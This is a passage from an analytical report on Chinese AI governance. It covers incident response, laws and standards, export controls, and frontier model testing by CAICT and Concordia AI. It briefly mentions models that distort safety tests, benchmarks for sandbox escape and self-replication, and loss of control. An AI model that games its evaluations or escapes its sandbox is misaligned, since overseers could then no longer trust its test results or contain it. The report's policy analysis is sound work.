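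A dispute over which of the top three levels applies need not delay the report, because the provider should notify regulators immediately at all three. For reporting, the important boundary is between Levels 3 and 4, and a company would struggle to justify classifying a false evacuation order sent to residents of several cities as a Level 4 ("general") incident.

The provider has to stop the false answers while it reports the incident. It could block questions about the explosion, cut the chatbot off from the web or suspend the whole service. TC260 lists suspension and retraining among the ways to contain an incident. Retraining would be unnecessary here if the retrieved page were entirely at fault, and suspending the whole service would take the chatbot away from people who use it for work. But if engineers cannot find the source of the story, a full suspension is safer.

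After removing the page, they test the service before restoring it. The provider afterwards audits its response and adds the case to its test library, so that it can test the next version of the chatbot on the same case before release.

### A model that helps with a cyberattack

The procedure is much less useful if a model is dangerous but has not yet harmed anyone. Suppose researchers find that a company's new model can guide a person with little training through a serious attack on a hospital's network, and they tell the company before anyone has used the model this way. Chinese testers have already found milder versions of the problem. In a November 2025 report, CAICT rated two of fifteen open-source coding models as high risk.

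The table draws on the accounts of the guide by Concordia AI and by Zhang and colleagues.

| Step | What the company can use | Missing criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring of a live service | Which dangerous abilities to test for, and when |
| Classification | Sharing attack techniques counts as a content incident | How to separate well-known tricks from a serious new ability |
| Grading | Importance of the service, business loss and social harm | How to grade harm that has not happened |
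| Reporting | Immediate reports from Level 3 upwards | What level of ability requires a report |
| Suspension | Power to stop its own service | When to withdraw a model before an attack |
| Recovery | Tests before the service resumes | How much the ability must fall before release is safe |

The main difficulty is grading the incident. Two of the three measures suggest a low grade because there is no business loss and no victim at the moment of discovery. Without clearly misapplying the guide, a cautious company could count potential harm to society and choose Level 2, while a less cautious one could choose Level 4, block the researchers' questions and mention the matter in a routine report.

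The CAC's reporting measures would not necessarily alert regulators to a dangerous AI model. If someone used such a model to attack a hospital, the hospital would have to report the incident within hours, but it might not know that an AI model had been involved. A developer that knew about the danger before the attack would have no network incident of its own to report.

Whether a company can suspend a model depends on how it released the model. It can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers. If it published the model's weights, other people will have copies, and TC260 has acknowledged that no update reaches all of them. For open models, the important decision comes before release, and the emergency guide offers little help at that stage.

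Zhang and colleagues propose to fill these gaps with frontier safety policies. A developer with such a policy decides in advance which dangerous abilities to test for, which test results will trigger safeguards and what those safeguards will be. Within China's existing system, they place writing the policy under preparedness, and regular testing under monitoring and early warning. Regulators could require developers to have a policy and pass the tests before registering a generative AI service. In the hospital case, the company would then have decided about release before the researchers found anything.

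The proposal would turn a general emergency procedure into oversight focused on frontier AI, and could do so without a new agency. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that developers can only set thresholds for dangers they foresee and may not keep their promises. The American company Anthropic wrote the first policy of this kind in 2023, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to put such policies into binding rules. A binding threshold would still depend on test results, which some models can distort.

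### Drills and international warning

The guide tells individual providers to hold drills. In March 2026, Miao Wei, the former industry minister, proposed an emergency mechanism that would extend these drills to several government departments. AI Safety in China reports that he also stressed that AI crosses borders and that countries need to cooperate against cybercrime.

A joint drill could expose problems that a company would not find by itself. In the hospital case, the CAC oversees the AI service, the police would investigate the attack, and health officials would have to protect patients. All three would need to agree beforehand on who could order the company to withdraw its model. Miao's proposal suggests that an experienced former minister thought the existing arrangements were inadequate.

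His article documents a proposal but does not show that any drill took place. Zhang and colleagues do not describe any exercise by Chinese ministries for an AI emergency, or any case in which a company activated the procedure in TC260's guide, but they did not set out to survey either. Companies may also have rehearsed or used the procedure privately. The response to OpenClaw is still the best public example of the system at work.

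Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that the State Council should have explicit legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies in extreme cases. His essay, which Concordia AI summarised in late 2025, called for strict conditions on this "safety valve" so that officials could not abuse it. The power would cover models that had not yet caused an incident, where the emergency guide is weakest. Zhou acknowledged that Chinese lawyers did not agree on the need for a comprehensive AI law.

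In November 2025, the specialist committee on AI of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a plan for emergencies that cross borders. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and about forty people contributed. They considered frontier risks, including attacks with weapons of mass destruction and the loss of control over systems approaching superintelligence.

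They proposed a system centred on the United Nations, with shared tools and platforms for testing models. Test results would feed a cross-border early warning system. If countries identified a catastrophic risk, they could activate emergency protocols that included suspending risky experiments and halting a model's deployment. These measures closely match the three parts of Xi's formula and are more specific about emergency response than any domestic Chinese document on AI emergencies that Concordia AI or Zhang and colleagues describe.

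CAC officials probably know the plan because of the agency's role as organiser, but that role does not make the plan policy. Concordia AI found that the official readouts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. The plan would also need other governments to agree on what counts as an emergency. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found that no operational criteria existed anywhere for deciding when an AI incident should move from national handling to international coordination. They proposed common triggers and thresholds that would leave each country free to choose its own response.

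In September 2026, TC260 repeated Xi's formula in version 3.0 of the Governance Framework and also called for "dynamic" awareness of risks and a rapid response to them. TC260, which also wrote the emergency guide, used the verb 推动构建 (promote the building of) for the system as a whole, so it was still describing the system as something to be built nearly seventeen months after Xi told the Politburo to build it.

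## Laws, binding rules and national standards since 2024

On 28 October 2025, the day Xinhua released the text of the Fourth Plenum's Recommendations, the NPC Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding an article on AI. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. The article is the highest-ranking legal text on AI from the period of the directives, but it requires nothing of companies. The requirements that bind them in practice are in lower-ranking departmental rules and in standards that are formally voluntary.

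### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, supplying data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It also commits the state to using AI in managing cybersecurity. The Third Plenum Decision uses the same Chinese term for "safety supervision", 安全监管, so the task now has a basis in statute as well as in a Party document.

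Article 20 commits only the state to act. Concordia AI pointed out that it creates no obligation for developers and belongs to the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, which describes what the government does. The article also doesn't address any particular danger, such as the use of models in cyberattacks. The same amendment raised to 10 million yuan the maximum fine for network operators whose failures do exceptional damage, but that fine is for breaching older duties to protect networks.

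The article may matter more as a basis in higher law for later CAC rules. Zhi Zhenfeng, a law researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called it a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI in an interview for Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). That seems generous, because the article commits the state to stronger supervision without specifying what regulators may demand or from whom. A company facing an expensive testing rule could fairly object that the article doesn't mention one.

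### A general AI law, still to come

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a draft AI Law for submission to the NPC Standing Committee. The 2025 plan dropped it and referred only to "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI", as AI Safety in China (2025) reported. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led one of the expert drafts of an AI law, argued in two newspaper essays that the approach was changing rather than stalling. She expected lawmakers to add AI provisions to laws already under revision, such as the Road Traffic Safety Law, while regulators issued "small, fast, and targeted" rules, with comprehensive legislation to follow eventually.

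The State Council's and NPC Standing Committee's legislative plans for 2026, both published on 11 May, partly support her view. The State Council wants to "accelerate" comprehensive legislation on AI's healthy development, and its list of bills includes a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, according to etnet, a Hong Kong financial news service. Legal Daily reports that the NPC Standing Committee put AI only among its preparatory projects. Other bodies are to research and draft these, and the committee will review them "as circumstances allow". In March the committee had promised only to strengthen research on AI legislation, so the plan to draft it is a step forward.

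The NDRC held a press conference on the Five-Year Plan on 3 November 2026. The next day, Caixin (2026) reported that China would speed up "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation and that it still had no dedicated national AI statute. "Comprehensive legislation" (综合性立法) could mean either one law or a coordinated set of statutes. "Foundational" (基础性) sounds more like a single framework law, but no official text has settled the point.

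Scholars have meanwhile written several drafts of their own. None has official status, and no state body has submitted one to the legislature.

- The first two came from groups at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law, and run to about 30 pages each. According to *AI Safety in China #20*, one expert draft gained protection for whistleblowers and wider ethics review in 2025.
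- Nanjing University's law school published a third on 9 April 2026. Concordia AI describes it as a 13-page "basic law" that leaves the details to later regulations. Its lead author, Chen Kun, wants separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector to accompany it.
- By October 2026 Concordia AI was covering expert drafts again, and Caixin tagged its November report with a Zhejiang University version.

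The Nanjing draft shows how a general law might treat powerful models. Article 25 bans certain uses, including terrorism, the manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance. Article 26 defines high-risk activities mostly by sector (courts, schools, hiring, finance and health care). It also covers systems whose capabilities for mass dissemination, automated decision-making or "social mobilization" could cause systemic risk. This partly defines risk by capability, but the capabilities are mainly those of a large media platform. The draft would cover a model that could design a pathogen because of the harm to life, but officials would need another rule to determine when to test for that ability.

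Zhang and Zhou Hui, the two lead drafters of the earlier proposals, addressed frontier models more directly in a *Science* article written with industry colleagues, including staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek. Concordia AI reports that they praised China's exemptions for research and open-source release but advised "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because people could misuse open ones in extreme ways. In a separate essay, Zhang and He Jiaxin proposed exempting open-source developers from duties such as algorithm registration if they met strict conditions, including non-profit use, published risk assessments and safeguards against misuse.

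### The case for going slowly

Officials and their advisers defend gradual legislation because the technology changes quickly and the wrong law could hold back an industry that the Five-Year Plan relies on for growth. Zhi told Legal Daily that AI's uses differ so much between industries that a single law could cover them all only in general terms. He would wait until lawmakers understood how AI develops, how industries apply it and how well the existing rules work. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, called early attempts at perfect rules "unrealistic and potentially stifling" in People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (2026). Two state media articles in April 2026 also argued against a unified law for now.

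Local legislatures are meant to supply some of the missing experience. *Outlook* (2026), a weekly magazine run by Xinhua, described local AI laws as exploratory steps toward a more forward-looking system of AI safety supervision law. A province can correct a mistake more easily than the NPC can. But lawmakers mostly learn from local laws about uses of AI that exist locally, and few places have a frontier developer.

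Zhang, Zhou and their co-authors argue in *Science* that growth is a reason for China to harmonise and simplify its AI rules, possibly through a consolidated law. Such changes would be unnecessary if piecemeal regulation were as convenient for companies as its defenders suggest. Zhi himself accepts part of this argument. He wants clearer liability within three to five years, and would eventually move algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment from departmental rules into higher law.

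The speed at which AI changes is a good reason not to write technical details into a statute, which lawmakers may not revise for a decade. It is a weaker reason not to pass a short law that gives a regulator the power to require tests and leaves the thresholds to standards. It is also not clear when Zhi's three conditions would be met, since AI will keep changing. Learning from accidents has worked tolerably for deepfakes and delivery algorithms, but it is a poor method where the first accident might be a catastrophe.

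Courts must decide AI disputes without waiting for new legislation, and on 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles for lower courts to follow. Chang Tsi & Partners' *China’s First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026) counts more than sixty publicly reported AI cases by August 2026 and finds that the articles create no new right or form of liability. Developers and providers are generally liable only if they were at fault, and judges are to consider how autonomous a system was and which risks its makers could foresee. A developer that ignored a known danger would therefore be in a weaker position, but only after someone had suffered harm and sued.

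### Rules on content, companionship and research

Departmental rules have moved faster. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard on the form of the labels. The CAC issued the measures with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator. Providers must put a visible label on synthetic text, images, sound or video that could mislead the public, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata and warn users when material is or may be synthetic. A provider may supply a file without the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility, but must keep a record for at least six months.

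The deep synthesis provisions already required labels. The new measures extend responsibility for labeling to the platforms that distribute content and the app stores that offer AI services. Labeling duties depend on the kind of content, so a crude face-swapping app has the same duties as the best video model in the country.

On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued the final rule on AI companions, which has been in force since 15 July. According to Concordia AI, the rule applies to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and exempts everyday tools such as tutoring bots and productivity assistants. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and need parental consent for users under 14. If a user appears to be at serious risk, such as suicide, the provider must take the necessary measures to help and must contact a guardian or emergency contact.

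The December 2025 draft had covered all human-like AI and required a staff member to take over the conversation in such cases. That would have been expensive with millions of users, and the agencies softened the requirement. They also tightened the rules for children, but the final version is looser than the draft on most other subjects.

The draft would also require a security assessment when a service launches, undergoes a major technical change, may pose a risk to national security or the public, or reaches one million registered or 100,000 monthly users, according to *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026). A new service would need an assessment regardless of its model's capabilities. The CAC took a similar approach in its April 2026 draft on "digital virtual humans", which covers cloned faces and voices. *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital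 Virtual Human Information Services* (Ma, 2026) describes duties that vary with a company's role in the service and penalties that rise with the seriousness of the violation.

On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions told universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they proceed. Certain high-risk projects also need a review by experts. Concordia AI notes that the final text of the measures dropped a phrase requiring committees only "where conditions permit". An institution may outsource reviews to a service centre, but the same centre cannot carry out both the initial and the expert review of a project. A committee could in principle stop a dangerous experiment inside a laboratory, which the rules on labelling and AI companions cannot do. The measures' effect will depend largely on supporting standards,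 which two state-backed institutes are preparing.

### Export controls and the first capability thresholds

The clearest numerical thresholds for frontier models come from the trade authorities. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Beijing last applied the catalogue to algorithms in 2020, after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

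The announcement's bans and licences were proposals, open for comment until 15 November, but its registration duty began at once. Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), a Beijing law firm, warns that an exporter that waits for the final catalogue may already be breaking the interim registration rule.

Six of the AI entries are bans. They cover technology that writes and disguises malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, models trained on China's most sensitive "core data", and high-performance agents for highly sensitive settings. Colville reports in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft rule's benchmarks for the cyberattack entry include escaping sandboxes and self-replication, which are central to the debate on loss of control.

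The other 17 AI entries would require a licence. They include the weights, source code and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions, which Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model;
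- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

The first threshold also appears in American rules, including California's SB 53. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no released Chinese model that had crossed it by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models had crossed the second threshold, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.

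The size and computing thresholds can give different results because many Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters at a time. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed for training by multiplying the parameters in use by the number of training tokens (pieces of text), and then by six. A hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion operations, or 9 × 10²⁴. That is less than a tenth of the computing threshold, although the model meets the size threshold exactly. A developer could also deliberately stay just under 2 trillion parameters, which may be one reason for the third condition, based on rankings. This condition is the vaguest. ChinaTalk notes that it covers global usage and training efficiency, and that the draft names no ranking body.

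Under the interim rule, a company must register before it sells listed technology abroad, licenses it to a foreign user or passes control of it to a foreign owner. According to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), the company must report the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value. Exporters judge for themselves whether their technology qualifies.

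The controls have wide exceptions. Foreigners may use a restricted model through an app or a programming interface without a licence, because the model stays in China. Technology that is already public is exempt, and new open-source releases would qualify for "automatic" licences. Concordia AI's headline described the rules as "not the end of open weight". The government may still add conditions, as the Jamestown Foundation expects in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

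The commerce ministry told reporters that safety was its first reason for the AI entries (IThome, 2026). It named attacks on infrastructure by non-state groups and said that AI must always remain under human control. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* questions this reason, pointing out that the list includes chip designs and software for linking large computing clusters, which carry little risk of misuse, and that Beijing left open the channel that keeps foreign customers dependent on Chinese providers.

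The critics are right about most of the list. ChinaTalk also groups the frontier-model entry with those that mainly protect intellectual property. The ban on attack technology is different, since an exporter gains nothing commercially from it and the stated danger is real. But the draft restricts only exports, so a Chinese company could build such a system and use it at home without any obligation to the commerce ministry under these rules.

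| Rule | Trigger | Main duty | Regulator | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling measures | Making or distributing synthetic content | Visible and hidden labels; platform checks | CAC, with the industry, police and broadcasting authorities | Those in existing laws and rules |
| Companion rule | Continuous emotional interaction with users | Protect minors; intervene when a user is in danger | CAC and four other agencies | Existing laws; for generative services, also warnings, correction orders or suspension under the 2023 measures |
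| Export registration, in force | Transfer of listed technology abroad | Register beforehand | Commerce ministry | No separate penalty reported |
| Export bans and licences, draft | The same, once the catalogue is final | Obtain a licence, or do not export | Commerce and science ministries | Loss of illegal gains, fines of up to five times their value, and possible prosecution under current technology-trade regulations |

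### Standards that companies cannot ignore

The national standards authority published China's first three standards on generative AI security on 25 April 2025, the day the Politburo met to study AI. TC260 had circulated drafts a year earlier, so Xi's remarks at the session cannot have shaped them. The standards took effect in November 2025 and cover services, training data and data annotation, which is labelling the examples a model learns from.

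The standard on services lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and field-specific problems. Providers test for them when they filter data, fine-tune a model, and check users' inputs and the model's answers. Models that run on a phone or other device must meet equivalent moderation standards, though AI Safety in China doubts that anyone can enforce this.

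The standard has detailed numerical benchmarks. TC260 had set the main pass marks in its February 2024 technical document, the basis for the standard.

| Test in the 2024 document | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People check training data | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Software checks training data | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Model answers questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
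| Model faces questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Model faces questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The requirement in the last row prevents a provider from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything sensitive. The final standard sets a minimum of 200 fine-tuning examples per risk, or 6,200 for all 31. TC260 cut the minimum share of annotations devoted to security from 30% in the draft to 3%, a large concession to companies that want most of their annotators to work on improving the product.

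A 90% pass mark makes sense for rude or politically awkward answers, where one more failure does limited harm, but not for weapons. A model that gave a working recipe for a nerve agent in one test out of ten would be extremely dangerous, so a regulator would want to know whether it could produce the recipe at all. The final standards contain no such test, and TC260 did not restore the long-term risks it had cut from the 2024 draft.

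All three standards are only "recommended", but they become compulsory in practice through filing:

1. Under the CAC's 2023 measures, a provider whose public service could sway opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm.
2. The provider uses the standard as its guide to the assessment, and hands over its keyword library and evaluation datasets with the filing.
3. Officials can then compare the filing with the standard's numbers. A provider that used some other method would have to persuade them that it was as good.
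4. Without a successful filing, the provider has no lawful way to offer the service to the public.

This route lets regulators change what companies must do by revising a standard, without the signatures that a new departmental rule needs. But like the algorithm registry, it misses laboratories that train models for internal use. They have nothing to file, and so no reason to run the tests.

Standards also matter in court. When a robot or self-driving car injures someone, judges deciding whether it was defective are to consider whether it met national and industry standards, according to Mondaq's *China's Supreme Court Issues Landmark Judicial Rules On AI* (2026). The National Data Administration proposed a related incentive in November 2026. Under its draft, an AI company could reduce its liability by showing that it had followed the law and taken reasonable measures against harmful output,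 etnet reports.

### Agents

TC260 made agent safety one of six priorities for AI safety standards in 2026. Its 90-page report on agents lists threats and proposes eight new standards. Concordia AI says six of them are priorities for the next one or two years. They cover matters such as testing agents, connecting them securely, managing several that work together and classifying their uses. A general security framework comes first among the six and will probably appear soonest.

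None of these plans binds a company yet. The mandatory agent standard now under way would apply directly rather than through filing, so it could cover agents whose makers have no algorithm to register because the product serves businesses rather than the public. Whether it covers frontier risks depends on which agents trigger its requirements. Requiring every agent to have limited permissions would usefully broaden oversight, while stricter tests for agents that can break into other systems would focus on frontier risks. TC260's report allows for both.

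### The two tests applied

The table applies the tests of breadth and capability to each measure.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Broader? | Triggered by capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | In force | Slightly; makes AI supervision a statutory task of the state | No |
| General AI law | In preparation; expert drafts only | Undecided | Undecided |
| Supreme Court articles on AI disputes | In force | Yes, across civil disputes | No; autonomy is one factor in judging fault |
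| Labelling measures | In force | Yes, to platforms and app stores | No |
| Companion rule | In force | Yes, to emotional harm | No |
| Ethics review measures | Final text issued | Yes, to research before release | Unclear; depends on which projects count as high-risk |
| Export registration | In force | Yes, to transfers abroad | Yes, for some entries |
| Export bans and licences | Draft | Yes, to transfers abroad | Yes, for some entries |
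| Generative AI standards | In force; needed for filing | Yes, to data, annotation and devices | No |
| Agent standards | In preparation | Yes, to a new kind of product | Not so far |

The export registration is therefore the only requirement in force that is clearly triggered by a model's capability. The exporter of a powerful model must file a form telling the commerce ministry where it is going, but need not test the model, add safeguards or delay its release in China. No measure in force makes a duty to test for dangerous abilities depend on how capable a model is.

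The export draft removes one excuse for inaction at home. Regulators have often had to rely on vague words such as "intelligence" to distinguish advanced AI from the rest. The commerce and science ministries have now set figures for computing power and size, and benchmarks for escaping a sandbox. The CAC could use them in its filing rules, but it would need someone able to run the tests.

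## Who tests frontier models in China

A rule based on a model's abilities works only if someone can measure those abilities. In China, developers must test the services they offer to the public before filing them with the CAC. State-linked institutes run their own evaluations, which companies can often sign up for. Private organisations and developers do the rest of the testing.

| Testing | Who runs it | Main subjects | Effect of a bad result |
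|---|---|---|---|
| Required by the state | The developer, for its filing with the CAC | Political content and other unlawful output | The developer may be unable to offer the service to the public |
| By state-linked bodies | CAICT and other institutes | Invented facts, malicious code, agents, devices | No legal bar to release |
| Private | Concordia AI, developers and their partners | Cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, loss of control | The developer decides |

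### What the state requires

The compulsory tests deal mainly with content, and none measures whether a model could design a pathogen or break into a hospital's network. China does not require regular red-teaming of frontier AI, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, according to Zhang Linghan, the law professor who led one of the expert drafts of an AI law. In an interview summarised in 2026 by ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, she said the system depends mainly on researchers to act ethically and to tell the government about problems in time. But the CAC's incident rules cover harm to networks and data, so a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in an unreleased model may have no duty to report it.

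The Singapore news outlet CNA reported in September 2026 that China had not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea Anthropic has advocated. Such monitors could watch a model during training and internal tests, before the developer has anything to file. The idea's American origin may make China less likely to adopt it. That month the state newspaper China Daily dismissed American executives' calls for slower development as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance.

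### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In August 2024, Sheehan suggested that a new Chinese body devoted to frontier safety would be a sign that the Third Plenum's supervision clause was about extreme risks. Six months later, the China AI Safety and Development Association debuted at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Its backers called it China's version of an AI safety institute, the kind of government body that Britain and the United States set up in 2023 to examine advanced models.

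*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of the Association, describing it as a network of existing institutions rather than a new agency. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Tsinghua is at the centre of the network, and the Association's listed address and telephone number are there. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, two of the scholars who have warned of catastrophic AI risks, are among the Association's leading figures.

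The oddest member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry with little connection to AI. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry association. Singer and colleagues suggest it might provide administrative support, or might be there to argue for development against the members most concerned with safety.

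Several groups had wanted to be China's safety institute. During 2024, rival institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a national institute. With a network, the government did not have to choose between them, and members kept their own work. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for example, helped build the Association but continued to direct a separate Beijing institute that appears to evaluate Chinese models.

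Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who publicised the launch, wrote that the Association was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues find claims of official backing credible but could not determine the Association's exact relationship with the government. They think the sponsor may have been the NDRC, the economic planning agency. The sponsor's identity matters because a ministry might be able to make a company hand over an unreleased model, which a university network cannot do.

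As of June 2025 the Association's main job was to represent China abroad. It gave Chinese experts a way to deal with foreign safety institutes outside the United Nations, Beijing's preferred venue. It showed few signs of taking on domestic work and did not test models itself. It had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had started with a budget of £50 million a year and employed more than 100 people. The Association's website was only in English, and its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

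The English and Chinese versions of the document presented at the launch differ in a more important way. The English calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence, while the Chinese calls for early warning (预警) but contains no word for "threshold". Setting a threshold requires choosing a test and a score, whereas a warning can rest on an expert's judgement. Both versions call for the world to have the means to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. They present this as a task for international cooperation and give no Chinese body the power to do it.

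Joint testing with other countries could have given the Association practical experience, but it was politically difficult. The US government had put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts dealings with foreign organisations, and the Trump administration was more interested in AI's opportunities than in its risks. Singapore, however, had worked with BAAI on red-teaming, and the British institute had approached Chinese organisations.

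Some members have the skills to test models. Singer and colleagues report that CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI have all evaluated models, on subjects ranging from output harmful to China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, though they say the quality and nature of this work are sometimes unclear.

PACEbench, which Concordia AI summarised in late 2025, is a test of hacking ability by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners. The researchers thought existing tests were too easy, so they built networks with several computers, uncertain targets and real defences. Seven frontier models could exploit some single flaws but did much worse on the larger networks, and none got past defences such as a web application firewall, which filters hostile traffic. The researchers concluded that models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. Less than a year later,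 a Chinese company withheld a model's weights because of its hacking ability, so tests like this soon need repeating.

### CAICT's evaluations

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, runs the most regular testing programme of any state-linked institute. It launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and recruits companies through the AI Industry Alliance, the state-backed trade body. The first edition covered some speculative subjects, including a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI.

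Later updates were more practical. One from May 2025 covered only hallucinations, and all fifteen models in the results hallucinated more than 10% of the time. Ding first took the narrow focus as a sign that the benchmark was shrinking, but withdrew the criticism when he found that CAICT had also been testing coding models in detail.

Of CAICT's known work, those tests come closest to measuring a frontier danger. CAICT released them in July 2025 and published them in full that November. They covered fifteen open-source models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. The testers asked the models to write harmful code, rewrite existing code for malicious purposes and explain code. CAICT rated the risk "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

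| Test | Result, as Concordia AI reports it |
|---|---|
| Non-experts ask for attack code | Working code in 32.7% of attempts |
| Code that could do real harm without any changes | 9.5% of outputs |
| Models face advanced attempts to trick them | Refusals in fewer than 40% of cases |
| Models are told to rewrite code maliciously | Resistance in 53.7% of cases |

Under the standard that guides CAC filings, a chatbot should refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of forbidden subjects. That figure is not directly comparable with CAICT's results, because CAICT's testers used tricks designed to defeat refusals. Still, Chinese developers evidently had much stronger reasons to block forbidden political answers than attack code.

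The rating reflects a model's safeguards more than its capability. A weak model that writes simple malware for anyone who asks can score worse than a strong one that refuses. The rating is useful to a company choosing a coding assistant, but a regulator deciding whether a model is too dangerous to publish as open weights would also need to know its full capability, since users can remove the refusals.

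CAICT also checked the content of the models' reasoning. In a joint test with the finance company Ant Group, it found that 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. Another Chinese reasoning model from 2025, which CAICT did not name, produced harmful content at three times its previous rate when testers tried to provoke it.

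For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The five categories covered models, development platforms, applications, the use of AI in security work, and infrastructure. ChinAI highlighted tests of coding model safety, AI smartphones and agents that automate security tasks, among others. Most of these extend testing to more products. One measures how much coding an AI does on its own. CAICT listed it under infrastructure, but it could also help track progress towards the self-improvement that TC260 warned about in its latest Framework.

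Registration gives CAICT access and cooperation, but it makes the results weaker evidence because a company that expects a bad result can stay away. CAICT also leaves most results anonymous, so a buyer may learn that two of fifteen coding models were high-risk without learning which two. Anonymity probably encourages companies to take part, and a regulator with access to the names could still act on the results.

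CAICT's 58-page report of November 2025 helps to explain why CAICT chose the subjects it did. The report divides "frontier risks" into models that resist alignment (training to follow human intentions) and AI that develops self-awareness. It gives top priority to severe dangers that current systems already display, medium priority to leaks from chatbots in certain industries, because these are likely but less severe, and medium-low priority to loss of control.

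This method can rank a risk with mild consequences above a potential catastrophe. The ranking depends on estimates of likelihood, and testing has to provide the evidence for those estimates. If CAICT seldom tests for loss of control because it considers the danger remote, it will be slow to notice if the danger grows.

Concordia AI was surprised that the report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance. CAICT wrote that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with the country's laws, policies and values.

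### The promises of seventeen companies

The AI Industry Alliance has also published safety commitments signed by seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues call them a domestic version of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. In Seoul, developers from several countries promised to write safety frameworks with concrete risk thresholds that would trigger protective measures. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign there, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed at the time of the Paris summit.

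Both sets of commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks them faces no legal penalty. The domestic set has the advantage that Chinese companies already deal with its sponsor. The Alliance works under the industry ministry's guidance, and its partner CAICT tests models, so the two could eventually check whether signatories keep their commitments.

The evidence on compliance is indirect and mixed, and none of it is an audit of all seventeen signatories. CAICT's coding tests covered models from two of them, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and found weak defences in all the models tested, though a model may have been finished before its maker signed. Alibaba's 2025 safety report did not discuss catastrophic risks. But DeepSeek later paid for an outside evaluation, and Z.ai delayed a release on safety grounds.

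### Concordia AI's independent monitoring

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is the best-documented private effort in China to track dangerous abilities in AI models. Concordia AI is independent of the state, although the *People's Daily* and a newspaper run by Xinhua have covered the platform. The platform tracks models from fifteen Chinese and foreign developers in four areas: cyberattack, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* says the platform is permanent because one-off evaluations by outsiders do not show how risks change over time.

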